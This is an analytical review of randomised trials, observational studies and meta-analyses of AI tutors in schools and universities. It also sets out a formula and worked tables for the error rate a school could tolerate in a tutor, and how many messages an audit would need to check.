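*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial of a study assistant with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o and searched course materials the instructor had selected. The researchers put 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, and randomly chose half of the instructors to have the assistant on their course websites.

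Final grades were lower in the classes with the assistant. Where the instructors taught the same course, the difference was 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, it was 0.29 SD and was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to college. Homework scores did not rise either.

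Students in these classes also used the course website on fewer days (0.51 SD) and participated much less in its discussions, assignments and quizzes (0.90 SD). Of their requests to the assistant, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% for feedback on their own work. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the assistant displaced more useful kinds of study.

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts this in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), citing figures from the paper itself. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in just one session. The assistant gave answers directly by default. It also had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of the term. Bartanen argues that the trial hardly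 tested tutoring, and that one would expect a tool so few people used to have no effect.

A simple calculation supports him. If the assistant lowered grades only for students who used it, the loss for each user would have to be enormous:

0.29 ÷ 0.15 = 1.9 SD

That would take an average student to about the 3rd percentile. A few sessions with a chatbot could not plausibly do this.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a blog post hostile to AI in schools, reports that their grades fell too. The post attributes this to the official assistant making AI seem expected or permitted, which might have led students to use ordinary ChatGPT for their coursework. But they already had ChatGPT, and it is hard to believe that a link on a course page changed their habits so much.

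Differences between instructors could also explain the results. Instructors set their own quizzes and mark their own students, so final grades are not based on a common test. If a few of the 15 instructors with the assistant marked more strictly or set fewer online quizzes, grades and recorded participation would be lower in their classes. The sample of 2,379 students does little to reduce this problem, because the trial randomly assigned 30 instructors rather than individual students.

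Liu, Sweet and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly to Bartanen, but a later version of their paper is more cautious. The earlier version, from October 2026, was called *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, and its abstract gave only the 0.37 SD loss. The later version's title refers to "access to" a tutor, and its abstract adds the weaker result for all courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues also say their findings concern the assistant as instructors set it up, and do not show what effect a tutor that guided students would have.

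The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, but much better evidence that students may not use a tutor even when their university provides one.

### Getting students to use a tutor

*Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials of an AI literacy tutor in US elementary schools. Some pupils worked alone, while others had an adult with them to keep them engaged but not to teach. Pupils had time set aside for the tutor, but nearly half of those who worked alone never used it. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week, although schools expected them to do two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report.

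The adults increased use of the tutor but did not measurably improve pupils' reading. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that this doesn't mean AI tutoring fails, because the pupils used it far too little to find out.

Low use also limits what the Tennessee trial can show about Khanmigo. If a chat after every mistake raised scores by 0.3 SD a year, roughly the average effect of human tutoring, and the benefit were proportional to use, pupils who chatted after 17% of their mistakes would gain only 0.05 SD. The trial could not have distinguished a gain that small from the effect of extra practice. Its results are therefore consistent with Khanmigo being ineffective or with it being effective but rarely used.

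Making the tutor more visible may not be enough to get pupils to use it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default on each exercise page, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils used it. After the trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start conversations during practice.

A tutor can also step in after each error, as the one that questioned adults about fencing problems did. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee county. After a wrong answer, pupils without AI could look at a worked example, while a tutor called Numi took others through the mistake step by step. The experiment also tested requiring pupils to get three answers in a row right.

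The three-in-a-row rule led more pupils to answer three questions correctly in a row, but Oreopoulos and colleagues found that it did not by itself improve scores on a later test. The AI tutor made pupils more likely to get the next question right. Combining the tutor with the rule produced the most encouraging results on a short test a week later, but Oreopoulos and colleagues describe even these gains as marginally significant and found them mostly on material the pupils had practised. Prompting pupils to use a tutor therefore solves only part of the problem, although one class session may be too short to show its full benefit.

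The design of a chatbot can also change how much other work students do. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,440 secondary students that compared a chatbot tailored to the curriculum with a generic one. The tailored chatbot raised the share of students who completed a module by 9.7 percentage points, while the generic one lowered it by 5.0 points. Being offered the tailored chatbot raised scores on an immediate test by 0.06 SD. The drop in completion with the generic chatbot gives some support to the idea that a chatbot can displace study. It also makes the Maryland researchers' explanation a little more plausible, though not for students who never used their assistant.

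### Trials with larger gains

A five-month trial in Taipei produced a larger gain than the one in Tennessee, but the gain came from how practice problems were chosen, not from the chatbot. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which students at ten high schools took introductory Python in 2025. Every student had the same lessons and chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, software chose the difficulty of each problem.

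The software estimated how well a student was doing, how far practice could take them and how fast they learned. It revised these estimates after each problem, with help from a language model that counted serious attempts (correcting a bug counted, but adding a space did not) and judged whether the student had asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. After each revision, the software simulated many possible sequences of further problems and gave the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result.

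At the end of the course, students took a written exam without devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28 SD), which would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra effort explains the gain. That is plausible, since a student who finds every problem too easy or too hard has little reason to persist. But more motivated students also spend longer and score higher, so the analysis can't prove that the extra effort caused the gain.

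The analysis included 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. Most of the reasons for excluding students, such as dropping out or cheating, could have been more common in one group than another, but Chung and colleagues found no significant difference in how many students each group lost.

The trial is strong evidence that a tutor works better with well-chosen practice. It did not test whether the chatbot itself helped, because all the students studied with it.

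Gains were much larger in a physics course at Harvard, where Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor built for the course with an active-learning class, in which students solve problems and discuss them instead of listening to a lecture. Each student had one lesson of each kind, and the groups swapped after a week. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor, measured by a test straight after the lesson. According to the website Live in the Future, the sample was 194 students and the AI tutor's advantage was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, with 49 minutes of study instead of 60, but the site wrongly describes the students as split into two separate groups.

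The trial compared the AI tutor with unusually good teaching, which makes the result impressive. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis that shares the original paper's title and uses its public data, calls the design solid but criticises the statistical methods. A bigger limitation is that the trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately. The trial shows that a carefully prepared AI lesson can teach physics well, but not that students would remember more at the end of term or keep using the tutor.

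Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also tested a single period of study, in the experiment mentioned earlier with 334 university students preparing for a paid economics exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average compared with a textbook alone. One group had the tutor throughout, while another had to read the textbook first, for 10 minutes according to 190researchblog. The group that had the tutor throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than the group that had to read first.

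The restricted group spent 10 minutes reading rather than attempting a problem and had less time to ask questions, which may explain why limiting help didn't improve learning as some would expect. As the paper's title indicates, the tutor didn't replace reading. But these students had come to a laboratory to study for a paid exam and had little else to do, so they might be less diligent at home.

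Results from countries with fewer teachers are also encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Henkel and others in eleven schools in Ghana. Pupils used Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, in two school sessions a week and gained about 0.36 SD. Potkalitsky notes in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that a World Bank programme in Nigeria improved English scores. That programme took place after school, so unless the comparison pupils also stayed behind for lessons, its gain would combine the effect of the AI with that of extra teaching time.

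Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* concludes from four randomised trials that tutoring systems with generative AI can do much of what human tutors do and can improve learning. The evidence supports this, but Potkalitsky objects that school districts rarely buy the whole arrangement that produced the gains. They usually buy a platform and a dashboard, and must find the time, lessons and supervision themselves.

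### Records that follow students without assigning them

Schools also collect data on students who use an AI tutor as much as they or their teachers choose. These records cover far more students than most trials, but heavy users usually differ from light users in other ways.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor that pupils can type to, talk to or draw for. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also worked on this study. In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

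Barshay stresses that the study can't show that Goblins caused the gain. Regular users may have been more motivated, and teachers decided who got which problems. The small amount of practice is another reason for doubt. If a problem takes five minutes, two a week add up to about five or six hours in a school year. At the rate measured in Tennessee, 0.0072 SD per hour, a gain of 0.11 SD would take about 15 hours. Some regular users did far more than the minimum, and Goblins may teach more per hour than Khan Academy. But part of the 0.11 SD probably reflects which pupils became regular users.

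The data on how much pupils used Goblins are more reliable than the estimate of how much they learned. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week, whereas Barshay's rule of thumb is that 5% of students use educational software as intended. Liu suspects it helped that pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher. However, only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more usual target.

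*Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyses millions of student interactions with ALEKS, a maths platform used from fifth grade to college, to examine the possible effects of students using AI that their school did not provide. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* explains that the study compares word problems with graphing problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but for a graphing problem would have to upload a picture and then redraw the graph in ALEKS. If students were using AI to avoid work, their behaviour should therefore change on word problems but not on graphing problems.

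After ChatGPT appeared, students began spending less time on word problems. By the end of 2025, the average time per problem had fallen by 31% among high school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, but had hardly changed among fifth graders. Time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same. In college placement tests, students also rushed through word problems when unsupervised, but took as long as before when supervised.

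Supervised scores also fell. Among students who practised in ALEKS and then retook the placement test, the share of word problems answered correctly fell from about 80% to about 60%, while results on graphing problems did not fall. The size of the drop is uncertain because FutureEd also describes it as a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, but a fall from 80% to 60% would reduce the odds by over 60%.

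The comparison with graphing problems rules out many other explanations. Pandemic closures or weaker maths teaching should have lowered scores on both kinds of problem. Worse reading could affect word problems alone, but it would not make students faster at them, or more accurate only when unsupervised. Copying from AI explains all these changes, though ALEKS did not record what else students had on their screens.

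The study compares different students in different years, so it cannot show how much a particular student lost by using AI. The students who retook a placement test in 2025 may also have differed from those who did so in 2021. Still, its results come from ordinary homework and exams, and they agree with the randomised experiments in which ready-made answers lowered later scores.

### Why pooled studies report larger effects

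A meta-analysis averages the effects found in many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, Fan, Ke and colleagues pooled 36 studies with 7,229 participants and found an average benefit of 0.50 SD, which would move a student from the 50th to the 69th percentile. Six earlier meta-analyses that they list found effects on learning between 0.39 and 0.86 SD.

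Few of the long trials come anywhere near these figures:

| Trial | Time with the tool | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson | Active-learning class | 0.73 to 1.3 SD higher |
| Fischer and colleagues | One study session | Textbook | 0.23 SD higher |
| Chung and colleagues | Five months | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | 0.15 SD higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Up to two school years | Remedial lessons, often with other software | 0.06 SD higher per year |
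| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | One semester | Same or similar course without the assistant | 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower |

One reason for the gap is that the meta-analyses count outcomes other than unassisted performance. Fan and colleagues included programming tasks, design projects, motivation and self-confidence, and some of these outcomes were measured by students' own ratings. They required each study to have a group without AI, but did not require students to take the final test without it. The average effect was lower, at 0.36 SD, for the results closest to an ordinary exam, such as test scores and writing marks.

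The pooled studies also tend to be short and small. Chung and colleagues examined the 44 studies of learning performance in another meta-analysis and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less. A typical study had about 36 students in each group. In a short study, students may work harder because the tool is new, and a researcher or teacher is usually there to make sure they use it.

Small studies exaggerate effects if researchers and journals mainly publish significant results. With 36 students in each group, and no adjustment for earlier scores, a difference has to reach about 0.46 SD to be statistically significant:

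1.96 × √(1/36 + 1/36) = 0.46

If the true effect were 0.10 SD, a study of this size could find a significant benefit only if its estimate were more than four times too high. The average of such published results would also be far too high, however many a meta-analysis included.

Null results are sometimes published. UMass Amherst reported a semester-long comparison of two economics classes, one of 29 students who could use AI and one of 28 who could not. The AI class was more engaged and confident, but its exam scores were no better. Eedi, the company whose platform hosted the LearnLM trial, warns that many null results stay unpublished. It also reports that a second trial of its own platform found a smaller effect that was not significant. Eedi attributes this to teachers who set homework on the platform but did not use the results in class.

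Weak comparators can also inflate effects. If one class gets an AI tutor, new materials and a keen teacher, and the other gets nothing new, the difference in results reflects all three. Fan and colleagues found their largest effect, 1.03 SD, where students used AI in collaborative learning. Group work can improve learning without AI, so this figure is misleading unless the comparison groups also worked together. They also included quasi-experiments, which do not assign students to the AI at random. By contrast, pupils in the Tennessee comparison group mostly had other maths software, and those in Taipei had the same chatbot as the treatment group.

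How much each of these problems contributes is uncertain. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between short and long studies, or between kinds of test, which counts against two of the explanations. But with only 36 studies, they could easily have missed a difference.

Part of the gap may also be real. Students in short studies usually have to use the AI, whereas most of the Maryland students never opened theirs. A meta-analysis could therefore estimate the effect of supervised use fairly well but still be a poor predictor of the results a school will get from buying a licence.

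Better evidence would require more studies that measure learning. Of the 88 papers Adak and colleagues reviewed, 34 reported a result for the learner or the task, but only the 10 mentioned earlier measured learning in real people. Causal evidence from schools is also scarce. L O L G O P reports that Stanford's review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found about 800 studies of AI in schools, of which only 20 could establish cause and effect.

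### Missing error rates

None of the long trials appears to report an error rate for its tutor. Oreopoulos and Low classified what pupils wrote to Khanmigo, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues classified what students asked their assistant, but neither team reports how many replies were wrong. Chung and colleagues had teaching assistants check the language model's practice problems but give no figure for mistakes in the chats. The seven-week LearnLM trial measured both errors and learning, but teachers removed the errors they noticed before pupils could see them.

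There is no direct evidence of how an AI tutor's error rate affects learning over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low did not count Khanmigo's mistakes, and pupils used it so little that the effect would have been hard to measure anyway. Pupils chatted with it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. If 5% of those chats had contained an error by Khanmigo, pupils would have seen one in fewer than 1% of those sessions, and the effect on test scores would have been too small to detect.

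Researchers could fill part of this gap without a new trial, because the conversations already exist. Two teachers could read a random sample of the tutor's replies and mark the errors, as Gupta and colleagues' reviewers did. If the sample covered enough students, researchers could also check whether those who received wrong replies did worse on later questions about the same skill. But students who make more mistakes tend to receive more wrong replies, so a fair comparison would have to be between students who had made the same mistake.

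## How an acceptable error rate could be set

No trial has measured how an AI tutor's error rate affects learning over a school year, so a school can't take an acceptable rate directly from data. It could look for a limit in official rules, or estimate one from how much correct help improves learning and how much errors harm it.

### What official rules require

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) contains England's safety standards for products that companies supply to schools and colleges. It sets no maximum error rate and deals with accuracy only indirectly. The department expects products to perform consistently as intended, and suppliers to test each new version before release and support their claims with robust, transparent evidence. Products should also avoid flattery and unjustified confidence, which make errors harder to notice.

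The standards are much more specific about products doing students' work for them. By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to try something or explain what they understand, and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing what a learner already knows.

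Under the standards, products should also track "cognitive offloading", which means getting the software to do one's thinking. Signs of it include clicking a button that reveals the solution and pasting text into an answer box. Teachers should get regular figures on how often students ask for this kind of help and how much they receive. The standards don't require a figure for the product's wrong answers, but products are supposed to record prompts and responses, which suppliers could use to count those errors.

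The EU's AI Act sets an accuracy requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that evaluate what students have learned, even when the results are used to steer their learning. *Article 15*, as reproduced on the European Commission's page, requires such systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions to state that level and the metric used. It gives no number and doesn't address how much of a student's work a system may do.

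Suppliers have until 2 December 2027 before this applies to education, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone it.

Many AI tutors will remain outside the high-risk education rules even then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limits those rules to systems intended for use in schools, colleges and other educational institutions. According to the Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide grades. The page also describes two tools that are not high-risk, a language app that students choose for themselves and that leads to no certificate, and a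 pronunciation tool whose feedback does not affect grades.

Some cases are unclear. A tutor that judges a student's answers and then picks the next exercise seems to evaluate learning in order to steer it. But the Commission's page excludes a learning companion for neurodivergent students that adjusts their materials and pace, because it is not intended to assess their learning or decide their grades.

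The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) suggest that teachers ask whether they can detect the AI's mistakes, and that schools ask whether anyone has audited the tool for reliability in their own context. They also list over-reliance as a risk.

The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on education policy, is more concerned about over-reliance than about errors. In the summary of its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, it warns that handing tasks to a general chatbot can improve students' work without improving their learning. There it recommends clear expectations on privacy, safety, bias testing, age-appropriateness, transparency and educational objectives, but does not list factual accuracy. In *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026), it adds that students may finish faster but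 understand less deeply when AI removes the struggle that learning requires.

### The break-even error rate

A school that wants to set an acceptable error rate has to estimate it. The simplest method is to find the rate at which an AI tutor is exactly as good as the alternative it is compared with.

Let a correct reply be worth g to a student's learning, compared with no help at all. An error that the student doesn't notice sets the student back by h. Students catch a share d of the errors, and a caught error does neither good nor harm. If a share e of the tutor's replies are wrong, the average reply is worth:

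(1 − e)g − e(1 − d)h

Let the comparator be worth a share a of g. For example, a is 0 if the student would otherwise have no help, and 0.9 if a textbook would do 90% as much good as correct replies. The tutor is better than the comparator if:

(1 − e)g − e(1 − d)h > ag

Rearranging this gives the highest acceptable error rate:

e < (1 − a)g / (g + (1 − d)h)

The top of the fraction is the advantage an error-free tutor would have. The bottom is the average loss from each error, which includes the missed benefit of a correct reply and the harm from believing a wrong one.

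For d, the best available figure is the roughly 15% chance that learners in Li and colleagues' experiment reported an error. Nobody has measured the other quantities, so the values of g, h and a below are only illustrations:

| Comparator | Limit if an undetected error costs as much as correct help gains (h = g) | Limit if it costs five times as much (h = 5g) |
|---|---|---|
| No help (a = 0) | 54% | 19% |
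| Half as good as correct help (a = 0.5) | 27% | 9.5% |
| 90% as good as correct help (a = 0.9) | 5.4% | 1.9% |

What the tutor is compared with matters more here than how harmful its errors are. Making errors five times as harmful cuts the limit to about a third, but comparing the tutor with a good textbook instead of no help cuts it to a tenth. A tutor that is wrong 10% of the time could therefore greatly help a student with nobody to ask but be a poor choice for a student with a good textbook.

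A tutor stops being worth using at these limits, so a school should aim well below them. The advantage shrinks linearly as errors increase, so a tutor at half the limit keeps half the advantage of an error-free one.

The limits apply to single replies, not to whole sessions. If the error rate is 5.4% and errors are independent, 67% of sessions with 20 replies will contain at least one wrong reply.

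The value of a can be estimated from Pardos and Bhandari's trial. Compared with no hints, ChatGPT's screened solutions added 15 points and human-written hints added 10, so a is about 0.67. The limit is then 18% if h = g and 6.3% if h = 5g. Before screening, 32% of ChatGPT's solutions contained errors, which is above both limits, so students would probably have been better off with the human hints than with the unscreened solutions.

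This estimate is uncertain because the trial couldn't reliably distinguish the two gains. If the human hints were as good as the correct solutions, a would be 1 and the limit would be zero, so any errors would make the tutor worse than the human hints.

How much an error harms learning is even less certain. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners with no feedback. Errors that students can easily test may therefore do very little harm, or even help. The harm from a false rule that a student applies for months could far outweigh the benefit of five correct replies.

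The formula also assumes that students still do the work. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, people given correct answers by GPT-5 ended up worse off than people who practised alone. This means g was negative, so that chatbot would not have been worthwhile at any error rate.

### Whether more use can make up for more errors

In *Research companion notes* and an accompanying essay with Lambert Schuwirth, Michael Rowe (2026) argues that a tutor with an error rate of 10% to 15% can produce more learning than a more accurate resource if many more students use it. Rowe and Schuwirth, who teach health professionals, point out that students often ignore excellent reference material. As their main example, they say a 90% accurate tutor used by 70% of students outperforms a 99% accurate system used by 10%.

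They multiply the benefit of each use by the share of students who use the tutor, U. With the symbols above, the average benefit per student is:

U × [(1 − e)g − e(1 − d)h − ag]

Use multiplies everything inside the brackets, so more use enlarges the result whether it is positive or negative. Heavy use can therefore make up for errors only if the tutor is already better than what its users would otherwise have.

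The next table applies this to Rowe's example, again with students catching 15% of errors. It gives the total benefit for 100 students, in units of g, if each user gets one reply:

| Comparator | 90% accurate, 70 users (h = g) | 99% accurate, 10 users (h = g) | 90% accurate, 70 users (h = 5g) | 99% accurate, 10 users (h = 5g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 57 | 9.8 | 33 | 9.5 |
| Half as good as correct help | 22 | 4.8 | −1.8 | 4.5 |
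| 90% as good as correct help | −6.0 | 0.8 | −30 | 0.5 |

Rowe is right about students who would otherwise have no help. For them, the less accurate tutor does more good overall with 1.2 times as many users if h = g, or twice as many if h = 5g, so it doesn't need seven times as many. But if students would otherwise use a good alternative, the less accurate tutor does harm, and each additional user adds to it.

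Rowe's own figures for maths tutoring lead to a similar conclusion. An earlier essay by Rowe supposes that 70% of students use a tutor that is right 87% of the time. Correct guidance raises a user's mastery by 15 percentage points, and 20% of errors persist:

0.87 × 0.70 × 15 = 9.1 points gained

0.13 × 0.70 × 20 = 1.8 points lost

The essay then multiplies the difference by 1.15 to allow for greater engagement and gets a gain of 8.4 points. The 15 points already seem to represent the effect of greater engagement, so this step probably counts it twice. Without the multiplication, the gain is 7.3 points across all students, or 10.4 points for each user.

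More importantly, the calculation doesn't subtract the value of anything the tutor replaces, although the formula has a term for this. Users would lose by switching if they gave up something worth more than 10.4 points (about 70% of the value of correct guidance), such as a study group or a set of practice problems with good explanations. Rowe's pessimistic scenarios all show a gain too, but they vary only engagement, use and how long errors persist, and still assume that the tutor replaces nothing useful.

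Rowe recognises this problem in the companion notes and says the right comparison is with what the tutor replaces. According to the essay, students who neglect their textbooks turn to friends, tired junior doctors and unchecked websites, which may be less accurate than the tutor. This is plausible, but each course would need to measure it. In the notes, Rowe suggests asking students to keep diaries of how they spend their study time.

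The example also assumes that a school must choose between accuracy and use. Textbooks may be accurate and unpopular, but making an AI tutor more accurate shouldn't drive students away. Rowe's notes suggest that students probably stop using a tutor when they notice its errors, so a 90% accurate tutor might lose many of its 70 users. However, a tutor that makes convincing mistakes could stay popular because students wouldn't notice them.

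Use of 70% is optimistic for a voluntary tool, given how little students used the tutors in the Maryland and Tennessee trials. If a school makes a tutor compulsory, use will be high whatever its error rate, so allowing more errors will not increase use.

The evidence that education corrects errors by itself is also limited. Rowe and Schuwirth cite a study in which Weijers and others gave an AI tutor known misconceptions. By the end of term, students who had used it did no worse on those topics than students who hadn't. Rowe and Schuwirth nevertheless warn that these corrections may fail with AI, because a chatbot can't be held to account for a claim as a teacher can and may agree with a student who challenges it.

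Rowe's argument therefore supports offering an imperfect tutor to students who have little other help, but not allowing error rates of 10% to 15% in general. Those rates are several times the limits calculated above for a school with a good alternative.

### Why one limit is not enough

A false rule does more harm than a slip in arithmetic, but an overall error rate counts them equally. A school could instead weight each kind of error by how much harm it does.

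Suppose that a minor slip costs 0.2g if the student misses it, and that students catch half of them. The average harm is 0.1g, and the student also loses a correct reply worth g, for a total of 1.1g. Suppose that a false rule costs 10g and students catch only 10% of them. The total is then 10g. If the comparator is 90% as good as correct help, the tutor can afford to lose 100g in every 1,000 replies:

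| Minor slips per 1,000 replies | False rules per 1,000 replies | Error rate | Total loss | Better than the comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.5% | 72g | Yes |
| 40 | 5 | 4.5% | 94g | Yes |
| 20 | 10 | 3.0% | 122g | No |

The tutor with an overall error rate of 4.5% passes and the one with 3.0% fails, because the second teaches twice as many false rules. A school that compared only the overall rates would choose the one that fails.

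Rowe and Schuwirth also propose different standards for different content. They want accuracy above 95% for drug doses and other facts that affect patient safety, and consider 85% to 90% acceptable for explaining concepts. In an earlier essay, Rowe proposed thresholds for feedback on writing of above 95% for grammar, 80% for organisation and 70% for style.

Setting standards by severity is sensible, but the 95% accuracy threshold for drug doses is too low, because it allows one wrong dose in 20. Even for students with no other help, this rate is acceptable under the formula only if an undetected error does less than about 22 times as much harm as a correct reply does good, and a wrong dose could kill a patient. Students also have an excellent alternative, since they can look up doses in a reference book. In one of their examples, Rowe and Schuwirth describe a net benefit from a tutor that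 is only 87% accurate on drug doses, which fails their own standard.

The limit is higher in subjects where students can check replies more easily. If h = 5g and the comparator is 90% as good as correct help, raising the share of errors that students catch from 15% to 85% raises the limit from 1.9% to 5.7%. A developer could therefore make some errors more tolerable by teaching students to check answers, provided that the students do so.

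Competent teachers disagree about style, so a 70% accuracy threshold for feedback on style means little unless the people who set it say whose judgement they are measuring accuracy against.

Prior knowledge affects both the limit and the number of errors a student sees. With the same values of h and a, the limit is 3.3% for a student who catches 60% of errors but 1.7% for one who catches 5%. The second student will probably also see more errors, because AI tutors make more errors when students are wrong. A tutor could therefore stay within a limit on average but exceed it for the students who need the most help.

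Beginners may also have more to gain from an AI tutor. If the student who catches 5% of errors would otherwise get help only half as good as the tutor's correct replies, the acceptable error rate rises from 1.7% to 8.7%. A rule that beginners need a more accurate tutor than other students would be wrong for some of them, although greater accuracy would benefit them all.

Age is a poor substitute for this information. In Helal and colleagues' study, older pupils were no better than younger ones at spotting the robot's errors. Younger pupils do usually know less, and they may find it harder to look things up. A school could base its limits on what pupils know and what other help they have, and use age only when it knows neither.

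A tutor can also have a low average error rate and still often be wrong on one topic. Suppose that 1% of a tutor's replies are about negative exponents and half of those are wrong, while all its other replies are correct. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, well below the 1.9% limit, but every pupil studying negative exponents will get wrong replies half the time. A limit therefore has to apply to each topic as well as to the tutor as a whole.

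### How much checking a claimed rate needs

A low error rate is hard to confirm because there are few errors to find. If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n messages is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For example, if a checker reads 100 messages and finds no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%. The sample needed grows quickly as the limit falls:

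| Error rate to rule out | Messages to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5.4% | About 55 |
| 1.9% | About 160 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

A tutor with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 3,000 messages without an error. Even a tutor with half that rate has only a 22% chance. Checking more messages and allowing a few errors is fairer. For instance, five errors in about 10,500 messages would also support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

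The same reasoning applies to the five errors found among the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. They give a rate of 0.14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.3%, which is low even at its upper end.

That interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for any errors tutors missed in the 2,691 drafts they sent unchanged. If one in 200 of those drafts contained an error, there would be 13 more errors, and the rate would be 0.5%, which is above the interval. There is no evidence that tutors missed so many. A second reader could test this by checking a random sample of the unchanged drafts.

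An auditor can estimate how many errors the checkers miss by planting known mistakes, much as exam boards do. If the checkers find 80% of the planted mistakes, they probably miss about 20% of the real ones too. Finding no real errors in 3,000 messages would then rule out error rates above about 0.125%, instead of the 0.1% it would rule out if the checkers caught every error. The planted mistakes need to be as subtle as the real ones, or the auditor will overestimate how many real errors the checkers catch.

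Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If 3,000 messages come from 150 conversations of 20 messages each, the sample may be closer to 150 independent observations than to 3,000, and finding no errors would then rule out only error rates above about 2%. Taking one message from each of 3,000 conversations would be better, although the checkers would have to read enough of each conversation to judge the message.

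A company could manage this checking, but it would be a lot of work for a school. At the speed of Pardos and Bhandari's checkers, 160 messages would take under two hours and 3,000 would take about 32 hours. Messages from conversations would probably take longer because checkers would also have to read the context. Separate limits also multiply the work. Checking 20 topics, each against a limit of 1.9%, would take about 3,200 messages.

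Checkers could save time by concentrating on the riskiest messages, such as replies to wrong answers and statements of general rules. They would find more of the most harmful errors this way, but to estimate the tutor's overall error rate they would have to adjust for how common those messages were.

An audit also applies only to the version that the checkers tested. The supplier can easily rerun the old questions on a new version, but people still have to read the new replies. The Department for Education requires suppliers to test new versions. This rule would be more useful to schools if suppliers also published how many messages they checked, who checked them and how many errors of each kind they found.
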